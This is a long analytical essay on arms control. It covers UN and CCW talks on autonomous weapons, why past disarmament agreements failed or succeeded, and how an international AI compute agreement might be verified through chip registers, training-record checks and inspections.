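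States can vote for such a resolution without committing to accept a treaty, which explains much of the gap between the 163 that backed the latest one and the 98 that were willing to consider binding rules a month later. The CCW's consensus rule was a further obstacle, because it lets a single state block a decision. The General Assembly cannot override such a block, since it has no authority to instruct the CCW's parties.

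Supporters had ways around the consensus rule. The Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations by a vote, as it did for cybercrime with only 79 states in favour. Panama wanted to explore Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy parties would have been enough. But a protocol has to be adopted the same way as the original convention, which was by consensus, so the objectors could probably have blocked it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded governments that they had a procedural option if consensus failed.

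They did not use it in November, and the September statements suggest why. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the subject elsewhere, because the CCW's strength was that it brought together states with different military interests. Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but argued it would hardly be effective if the states best able to build these weapons stayed out. The governments that went outside the CCW to ban landmines had accepted a treaty without some of the major producers.

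### The case against a treaty

Russia mainly argues that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law requires an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon it uses. In Russia's view, a commander who sends out a drone that cannot meet these requirements already breaks the law, so a new treaty would only restrict lawful weapons.

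Treaty supporters reply that the law assumes a person who knows what they are attacking, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when and where. The general rules still apply, but governments can disagree widely about what they require, and Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, because the weapons would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. This reply makes a good case for clearer rules but is less decisive on whether they must be binding, since a detailed military manual could also reduce the disagreement if governments followed it.

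The objectors also argue that autonomy may save civilians. Software does not panic or tire, and it may identify a vehicle more reliably than a frightened conscript. In 2018 the United States submitted a paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits, which described, for example, munitions that disable themselves if they miss their target. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

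Even if this is true, lower error rates need not mean fewer deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews hit the wrong target in 5 of every 100 strikes and autonomous weapons in 3 of every 100. Over 1,000 strikes, that would be 50 mistakes with human crews and 30 with autonomous weapons. But if autonomous weapons are cheap and fast enough for commanders to order 3,000 strikes, the number of mistakes rises to 90. Civilians may still be better off if the extra strikes replace artillery fire on towns. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still allow many of the gains in precision against tanks and missile launchers.

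A third group of objectors considers a treaty premature. India does not want rules that stigmatise a technology still changing quickly, and it noted that states face different threats. The United States listed questions that needed more work, including when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. Norway and Mexico answered that negotiators could settle such questions during treaty talks. The objection is weaker now that every party has accepted a working definition, but they interpret it in conflicting ways, so some of the work remains. According to a UN record of an earlier debate, some delegations have called for a moratorium until a treaty exists.

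Türkiye, which opposes any binding instrument, added the condition that nothing in the report should require a government to share source code or training data. Without access to either, outside inspectors would find it very hard to establish whether a weapon can choose its own targets.

### Weapons in use during the talks

When the talks began in 2013, autonomous weapons were mostly a prospect. In March 2026, in den Bosch warned that technology would overtake governments if they waited much longer. By September, countries were already developing and using autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

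The war in Ukraine created a strong practical reason to make weapons more autonomous. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers on both sides have built drones that can finish an attack alone after the pilot has chosen a target. Because a person still chooses the target, such drones may fall outside the new definition. But getting a drone to search for a vehicle, rather than follow a chosen one, is largely a matter of changing its software. An army that forgoes this change accepts that more of its drones will miss, while its enemy works on the same problem.

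The controversy in Gaza has been about software that recommends targets to people. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked the information independently. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the American military's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

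Neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) warned that such decision-support software might lead to many more civilian deaths and still escape scrutiny, because lawyers and diplomats were concentrating on weapons that act alone. A treaty based on the September definition would probably not have covered either system. The reports about Lavender suggest that a person may formally approve a strike while exercising little judgment.

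Use in war gave governments more to lose by renouncing autonomous weapons. A country that already had factories, trained units and an enemy with similar weapons would be giving up part of its defence rather than a future option. The wars also made the dangers easier to see, and support for negotiations grew from the 42 countries of the September 2025 statement to more than 70 a year later. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the change, because the first counts the signatories of one statement while the second adds up positions expressed in several ways. The American vote against the 2025 resolution is also uncertain evidence of the wars' effect, because a new administration sceptical of many UN processes had taken office that January.

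### Consensus or military interest?

Critics of the CCW blame its procedure. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, describes the talks as subject to a "minority rule". Under a two-thirds rule, a mandate to negotiate a treaty would have needed the votes of 86 of the 128 parties. It would have passed in November 2026 if at least 86 of the 98 states on the campaign's list were parties and voted in favour. By this rough test, the consensus rule is enough to explain the missing mandate.

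The consensus rule does not explain why anyone objected. Under the same rule, CCW parties agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded shells and bombs after a war, soon after deciding to negotiate one. The major armies could accept that protocol because it left them free to keep using those weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would take away something that several of them expect to need, and deciding by vote would not have changed that. The United States and Russia could have stayed out of the resulting treaty, as they stayed out of the landmine ban.

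Hesitant governments also differ in their military interest. Japan and South Korea want major powers to stay in the talks, and France would accept a mandate to negotiate but offered to help find one that everybody could support. These governments might well join a treaty if the United States did. The consensus rule gives them little reason to say so, because nobody has to vote and the firmest opponents do the blocking for them.

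The rule has had some benefit. American and Russian delegates spent three years on the details of a text they might have ignored had others written it elsewhere, and they accepted a definition that their lawyers will have to take into account. A treaty written by supporters alone would have had stronger prohibitions but less influence on those two armies. It is uncertain how much the September text will influence them, since it binds nobody and both governments helped weaken it. The largest powers also need the Geneva talks less because they can deal with one another directly. In November 2024, for example, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

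The strongest armies thus remain unrestrained mainly because of their military interest in these weapons, while the consensus rule is what has mainly kept the other states from writing rules for themselves. Those states could avoid the consensus rule by moving the talks out of the CCW. As with landmines, a ban without the leading producers might still restrain many smaller armies, and it could keep autonomous weapons that target people out of police forces. It would do little to protect soldiers and civilians in a war between countries that had refused to join.

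## What the failures share, tested against agreements that succeeded

Military interest explains much of the deadlock over autonomous weapons, and the consensus rule explains part of it. In the other five cases, governments disagreed about who should disarm first, could not check on one another, or feared a rival outside the agreement. Comparing the failures with agreements that worked helps show which of these possible causes mattered.

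In this table, "yes" means that a condition was present, not that it caused the failure.

| Possible cause | Atomic energy | Biological weapons | Missiles | Landmines | State hacking | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state can block | Yes: Soviet veto | Yes: consensus | Yes: only two parties | Partly: in the CCW, not in Ottawa | Yes: consensus | Yes: consensus |
| Weak verification | Partly: strong plan, refused | Yes: no inspectors | Partly: inspections stopped early | Yes: self-reporting | Yes: attacks are deniable | Yes: no means of checking software |
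| Disputed sequencing | Yes: who disarms first | No | Partly: China wants others to cut first | No | No | No |
| Disputed definitions | No | Yes: what is a weapon | Partly: drones and launchers | No | Yes: "information security" | Yes: what is autonomous |
| Forum shopping | No | No | No | Yes: Ottawa | Yes: two rival groups | Partly: Assembly votes |
| Deployment before agreement | Yes: American bombs | Partly: earlier programmes | Yes: large arsenals | Yes: worldwide use | Yes: routine hacking | Partly: during the talks |
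| Unbound third power | No | No | Yes: China | Yes: Russia | No | No |
| No agreed response to a breach | Partly: penalties disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: no binding rule to breach |

Some entries are matters of judgement. The atomic plan of 1946 proposed strong controls, but Moscow refused them and offered much weaker ones. The biological weapons talks avoided the problem of a power staying outside the agreement only because the other governments gave up when the United States rejected the protocol. Had they gone ahead without the United States, they would have faced that problem, as the landmine ban did.

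The number of cases in which a factor appears is a misleading guide to its importance. Sequencing was a central dispute in only one case, but it may have prevented a deal there. Nearly every case lacked an agreed response to a breach, but the landmine ban also lacks one and has survived several alleged breaches.

### Three agreements that worked

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Each could detect explosions in the air from their fallout, but a small underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It lowered its request from about twenty visits a year to seven by early 1963, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would allow only two or three. That summer the three governments left underground tests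 out of the ban and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors and no penalties, and France and China refused to join. The three original parties have nonetheless kept their tests out of the atmosphere ever since. To reach this agreement, they gave up a wider ban that would have covered underground tests too, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

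The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties first agreed to cut these chemicals by half by the end of the century, and later to stop producing them altogether. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so the largest producers had less reason to resist. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out more costly as membership grew. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to cover their costs. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

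To explain such results, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country. The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

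The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest comparison with the failed biological weapons protocol, because chemical plants are also dual-use. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, finishing in 2023, and they also inspect commercial factories. To make the factory inspections tolerable, the negotiators sorted chemicals into lists by risk and let companies cover sensitive equipment. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Blocking one takes a three-quarters vote of the convention's 41-member council, whereas a simple majority could have blocked an investigation under the biological protocol.

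No government has ever requested such an inspection, and international investigators found that Syria's air force used chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013. But the main military powers accepted inspectors and destroyed their declared stocks, which is more than the biological weapons talks achieved.

| Possible cause | Test ban, 1963 | Ozone, 1987 | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
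|---|---|---|---|
| One state can block | Yes: three-power talks | Partly: large producers could stay out | Yes: consensus |
| Weak verification | No: fallout is detectable from outside | Partly: self-reporting, checked against the air | No: inspectors |
| Disputed sequencing | No | Yes: settled with time and money | Yes: settled in 1991 |
| Disputed definitions | No | No | Yes: settled by purpose and by lists |
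| Forum shopping | Yes: from an 18-nation committee to Moscow | No | Partly: separate American–Soviet talks |
| Deployment before agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbound third power | Yes: France and China | At first: China and India | Partly: Egypt, Israel and North Korea |
| No agreed response to a breach | Yes | No: members can lose trading rights | Partly: members can vote for penalties |

In all three successes, the technology had already been deployed before the agreement, so earlier deployment alone does not prevent one. A single state's power to block is not enough either, since negotiators wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body that could not even agree to begin talks on landmines a few years later. They also overcame a sequencing dispute much like the one in 1946. In 1989 the United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its chemical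 weapons until every country able to make them had joined, but it dropped the demand in 1991.

Weak verification best separates the failures from the successes. All three successes dealt with something that others could detect from outside or that inspectors could examine on acceptable terms. But in all three, governments also had a replacement for what they gave up, an advantage the table does not show. Weapons designers moved their tests underground, manufacturers switched to other chemicals, and armies that destroyed nerve gas kept weapons they considered more useful. The INF Treaty fits this pattern too, since both sides kept missiles on ships and aircraft.

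A treaty that requires little of states is easier to conclude and to obey. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, cited in Pratt's *Race to the Bottom?* (2018), define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard the test ban was fairly shallow, because the weapons programmes continued. Ending CFC production was deeper, because without the protocol many companies would have kept making a cheap and profitable product.

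### Why inspections can be dangerous

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to save money by limiting their weapons and admitting inspectors to prove that they are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they seldom do so because inspectors may learn more than whether the other side is complying. A team that confirms a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by exploiting what it learns.

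Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the condition for deterring secret arming is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is the value of arming successfully, and *k* is its cost. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

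Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.2. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and τ must be at least 0.375 to deter it. If the technology becomes easier to build in secret and λ rises to 0.3, τ must be at least 0.71. Now suppose any inspection thorough enough to raise τ above 0.5 would reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. When λ is 0.2, inspection that puts τ between 0.375 and 0.5 would satisfy both governments, but when λ is 0.3, no level of inspection would.

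If inspections posed no danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the watching side no worse off militarily than it would be without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking example. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took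 the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the decision to invade in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have shown allies as well as enemies how weak its defences were. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

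The talks that led to the INF Treaty are a better test, because the same two governments failed and then succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and factories. From 1986 they developed a narrower system, which included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' objections to inspectors were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

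Governments in these cases saw the danger and sometimes acted on it, but the cases do not show how often it was the main obstacle. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the importance of the cases, not the share of spending that better inspections could have prevented.

### Did the governments want a deal?

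A common objection is that verification matters only to governments that would accept some agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal, and that today they do not appear to be. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments pursue limits for different reasons, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. A government that wants an advantage may reject even a fully verifiable treaty if it would lock in an unfavorable balance of forces.

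Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. If both sides know how an arms race would end, they can agree on that result now and save the money. This works only if they expect the same result, which Coe and Vaynman assume in their model.

For example, suppose two rivals are competing for influence worth 100 in all, and each would lose 10 by racing. If both expect the race to end 60 to 40, they would be left with 50 and 30 after those losses, so an agreement would give them another 20 to share. But if each expects to win 65, each will demand at least 55 to stop. Those demands add up to 110, which is more than there is to divide, and inspections can't fix that. Washington's belief in 1946 that it might keep its atomic monopoly for twenty years had this effect because it made the American lead look worth more than any likely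 agreement.

Changes inside a country can also make an agreement possible. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can lead adversaries to cooperate. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks. This makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from better inspection methods and how much from a leader more willing to use them.

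The theory also explains why governments sign agreements better than it explains why they later leave them. Washington and Moscow had solved the inspection problem for the INF Treaty, but the treaty still collapsed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* lists two other abandoned treaties, on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights, that also let rivals observe one another's forces.

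### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The inspection problem is much harder for some technologies than for others. Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling something dual-use does not explain why states could limit missiles but not satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask two more precise questions in *Dual Use Deception*.

One question is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder the distinction, the more closely inspectors have to look. The other question is how widely armies and industries use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, a risk that is small when the technology has few uses.

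| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Close inspections are acceptable: nuclear material | "Dead zone": hacking tools, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies since the early modern period, some of which changed category over time, and examined states' attempts to limit them. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an important agreement, a ban without inspectors. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is confined to a few sites with few other uses, so countries could admit inspectors without exposing the rest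 of their armed forces.

Weapons in space became harder to limit between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell scientific satellites from possible weapons, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also disable one, and armies and companies depended on satellites for many purposes. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same governments agreed on missile limits during those years.

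Chemical weapons are a mixed case because armies made little use of them, while the chemical industry is widespread. Inspectors could learn few military secrets but many commercial ones, so companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Biological weapons inspections would have raised the same commercial problem and a more serious military one, because American officials feared exposing secret defences against germs.

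The classification has weaknesses. Only two technologies fall into the most favourable category, and scholars classify every technology already knowing how the negotiations ended, although Vaynman and Volpe published their criteria. Their explanation of why missile limits succeeded in the 1970s, after an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, also competes with Coe and Vaynman's. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say the limits became possible because missiles went into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. The two changes happened at about the same time, and both probably helped.

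Landmines show the limits of the theory. They are easy to recognise, and the Ottawa Convention has no routine inspections, although a majority of its members can send a fact-finding mission to a country suspected of a breach. The largest military powers still stayed out because they wanted to keep their mines. Vaynman and Volpe ask only what difference technology makes when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case in practice. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and suggest that governments regulate conduct instead of capabilities, though that approach has worked poorly for hacking.

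### When a second forum weakens the rules

Forum shopping has a bad reputation because it lets reluctant governments choose the weakest rules. Pratt shows that a second institution can weaken or strengthen cooperation, depending on whether it offers the same benefits as the first.

In his model, each government has a policy it would choose for itself, and an institution rewards governments that meet its standard. Suppose three governments would choose policies that score 40, 65 and 70 for strictness. The institution requires a score of 80 and offers a reward worth 30, and a government loses 1 for each point it improves. The two stricter governments improve by 15 and 10 points, and the third doesn't change its policy because it would lose 40 to gain 30.

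A rival institution now offers the same reward for a score of only 50. The two stricter countries already qualify, so they stop improving, and the third raises its score by 10. Total improvement falls from 25 points to 10. But if the rival's reward is worth only 12, the stricter countries prefer the demanding institution and the third country still gains slightly by meeting the easier standard, so total improvement rises to 35.

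Pratt tested this by comparing development banks with election monitors. Development banks offer similar loans, so a borrower can look for the one with the easiest conditions. Election monitors differ more, because approval from a strict organisation is better evidence of a fair vote. As he expected, additional monitoring bodies were associated with larger changes in government policy. Additional development banks had no discernible effect. His evidence therefore gives more support to the theory's claim that additional organisations can increase policy change than to its claim that they can reduce it.

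The same reasoning helps explain why about 50 states blocked a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. A stricter convention already banned the weapons, and fewer governments would have joined it if they could have earned the same approval by joining the weaker treaty. The CCW's landmine protocol did less harm because it gave members little of the prestige that came with joining the Ottawa Convention.

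A second forum can also help by changing who takes part. Negotiations on the 1963 test ban moved quickly once three governments met in Moscow without the other members of the disarmament committee. During the chemical weapons talks, American and Soviet officials exchanged data and tried out inspections bilaterally, which helped the larger conference. The Carnegie Endowment sees similar advantages for AI in dividing work among several bodies with different members, but it cites cyberspace as a warning of how far rivalry can fragment such a system. The two UN groups on hacking had overlapping tasks and the same two leading rivals, so creating the second group did little to resolve the rivals' dispute.

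### Decisive causes, contributing causes and symptoms

The most important cause of failure is that a government whose participation is essential expects to do better without the agreement's limits. Better inspections would not persuade such a government to join. The United States and Russia stayed out of a landmine ban that had no routine inspections, and they resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons before anyone had proposed a serious way to verify compliance.

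When the essential governments do want a limit, the decisive obstacle is usually the lack of a safe way to verify it. The test ban is the best example, because the three powers said they wanted to end all tests but agreed to end only those they could detect from outside. However, they may have wanted a complete ban less than the argument about inspections suggested, since the gap between three inspections a year and seven was small and weapons laboratories on both sides wanted to keep testing.

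A third power that isn't bound by an agreement can contribute to its failure, but how much depends on what the agreement limits. French and Chinese tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead in the 1960s, so the test ban survived them. China's missiles later did affect the balance that the INF Treaty and New START were meant to preserve, and may have been nearly enough on their own to end those agreements.

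The lack of an agreed response to a breach matters more to an agreement's survival than to its creation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American research group, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF dispute partly supports this, since six years passed between the first suspicions and the public accusation. An agreed penalty would help only if it took effect without another difficult political decision. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined come close to this, because they were part of the original agreement.

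Disputes over sequencing and definitions can stop a negotiation, but governments that want an agreement have found ways around them. The ozone agreement gave developing countries extra time and money, which persuaded them to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by its purpose, as the biological ban does, and adds lists of chemicals that help inspectors decide where to look. Governments give up more when they limit a technology they have already deployed, especially during a war, but the successful agreements all restricted things already in wide use.

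Blocking and forum shopping happen mostly because great powers don't want a deal. The history of the CCW suggests this, since the great powers' reluctance came before its consensus procedure and helped to shape it. In the 1970s Sweden, Mexico and other non-aligned countries campaigned for bans on several conventional weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to be seen wrecking a humanitarian cause, so they stayed in the talks, favoured decisions by consensus and steered the text towards weaker rules.

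The consensus rule still does some harm of its own. Negotiating without it made the landmine ban possible, although removing it would have made little difference to Moscow in 1946 or Washington in 2001.

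## Whether an AI agreement could be checked

If Washington and Beijing both wanted to limit AI, each would still need a way to check on the other without exposing too much of its own work. Negotiators found a way to do this for missiles but not for biological weapons. Whether they could do it for AI depends on what the two governments would limit. Inspectors could already count the chips in a large data centre, but they would have little chance of finding a small team secretly testing a new training method.

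### What inspectors could observe

| Limit on | Inspectors could observe | They would struggle to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Published policies, some equipment | What software decided in an attack |
| Training above a threshold | Chips, electricity use, computing records | Training on undeclared chips |
| Deployment | Tests of a declared model, the data centres that run it | Copies of the model elsewhere |
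| Research | Staff, code and plans at known laboratories | Small experiments |

Military use is hard to check because the evidence is inside systems that no government wants to open to a rival, such as those that control nuclear weapons. Even full access might not be enough to verify compliance. Current methods can partly trace how a model produces its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that they do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

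A limit on training is easier to check because negotiators can state it as a number. Developers measure a training run by how many arithmetic operations it takes, and the largest runs use thousands of chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a set number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

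Rules on deployment might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use was the one the developer had tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing this in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both governments have approved. The paper warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

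Research leaves the fewest traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than that of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

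### How the checks would work

Most proposals begin with AI chips, because few companies can make them. Each government would declare how many chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras. Factories would register each new chip, and inspectors would track it to a monitored data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

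Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere.

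Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what the chips are being used for. Training draws a lot of power steadily and moves a lot of data between chips, and software has used such signs to identify it with 95 per cent accuracy in a cooperative setting. Ansari finds no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Inspectors could also read logs and question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that these simple methods together would make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. That comparison is reasonable for a site that inspectors can enter, but a run would be easier to hide at a site they don't know about.

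A more exact method is to check the developer's records. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and notes which data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors repeat the training for a few of these intervals, chosen at random. If they get the same result, the record is probably genuine. They then add up the computing time that the verified records account for and compare it with the total the chips could have provided.

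Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified records account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. A developer limited to 10²⁵ operations would need almost three years of such gaps to exceed the limit. If the records accounted for only half the chip-hours, two months would be enough.

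The hard part is finding somewhere to repeat the training. The developer would have to hand over code and data, so both governments would need to trust the computers that inspectors use, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Other proposals would build the checks into the hardware. A chip could count its own operations, or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. Baker and colleagues expect such features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or altered. Devices attached to the chips could instead record the data passing between chips or the power they use, and some could be fitted to chips already in service.

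These methods only work on chips that inspectors know about. To find others, governments would rely on satellites, spies and informants. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers too, which Scher thinks is practical because perhaps only tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. Interviews will cover less of the work as AI systems, which developers can copy, take over more of the research.

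### What is ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and found that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed. The table combines his ratings with the other surveys' judgements.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Usable now | Takes many inspectors, and governments must admit them |
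| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Chip register | Near-term | Misses chips sold before it began |
| Location by timing | Near-term | Chips must protect their keys |
| Repeating declared training | Needs research | No computers that both sides trust |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Needs research | No working prototypes, and governments may tamper with them |

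Ansari cites an estimate that the features inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If companies had started at the end of 2026, such chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in under two years. They also argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre and disconnect cables has less need for chips that report their own activity.

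Access for inspectors does not help with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips under control and finding chips outside the system. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

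Satellites can usually detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, because it needs large cooling equipment. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. If the owner tries to hide it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

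In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) list the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges, but they think verification may be workable. Both can be true if governments can accept some uncertainty. How much they can accept depends on how much damage an undetected violation could do.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear weapons

Baker, who later led the six-layer survey, makes the most developed case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. His argument covers only training on thousands of specialised chips with checks built into them.

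Baker reviewed nuclear agreements on the spread of weapons, the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and testing. In each area, the strongest verification system in widespread use had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did worse. Before the 1990s, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's.

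He answers the likely objections to AI inspections. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but he roughly estimates they would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. Officials may lack legal powers and precedents, but all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

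The argument depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly when they want to. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 show that engineers still have most of the technical work to do. Baker also notes that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, so they were less willing to pay for inspections than they had been for nuclear weapons.

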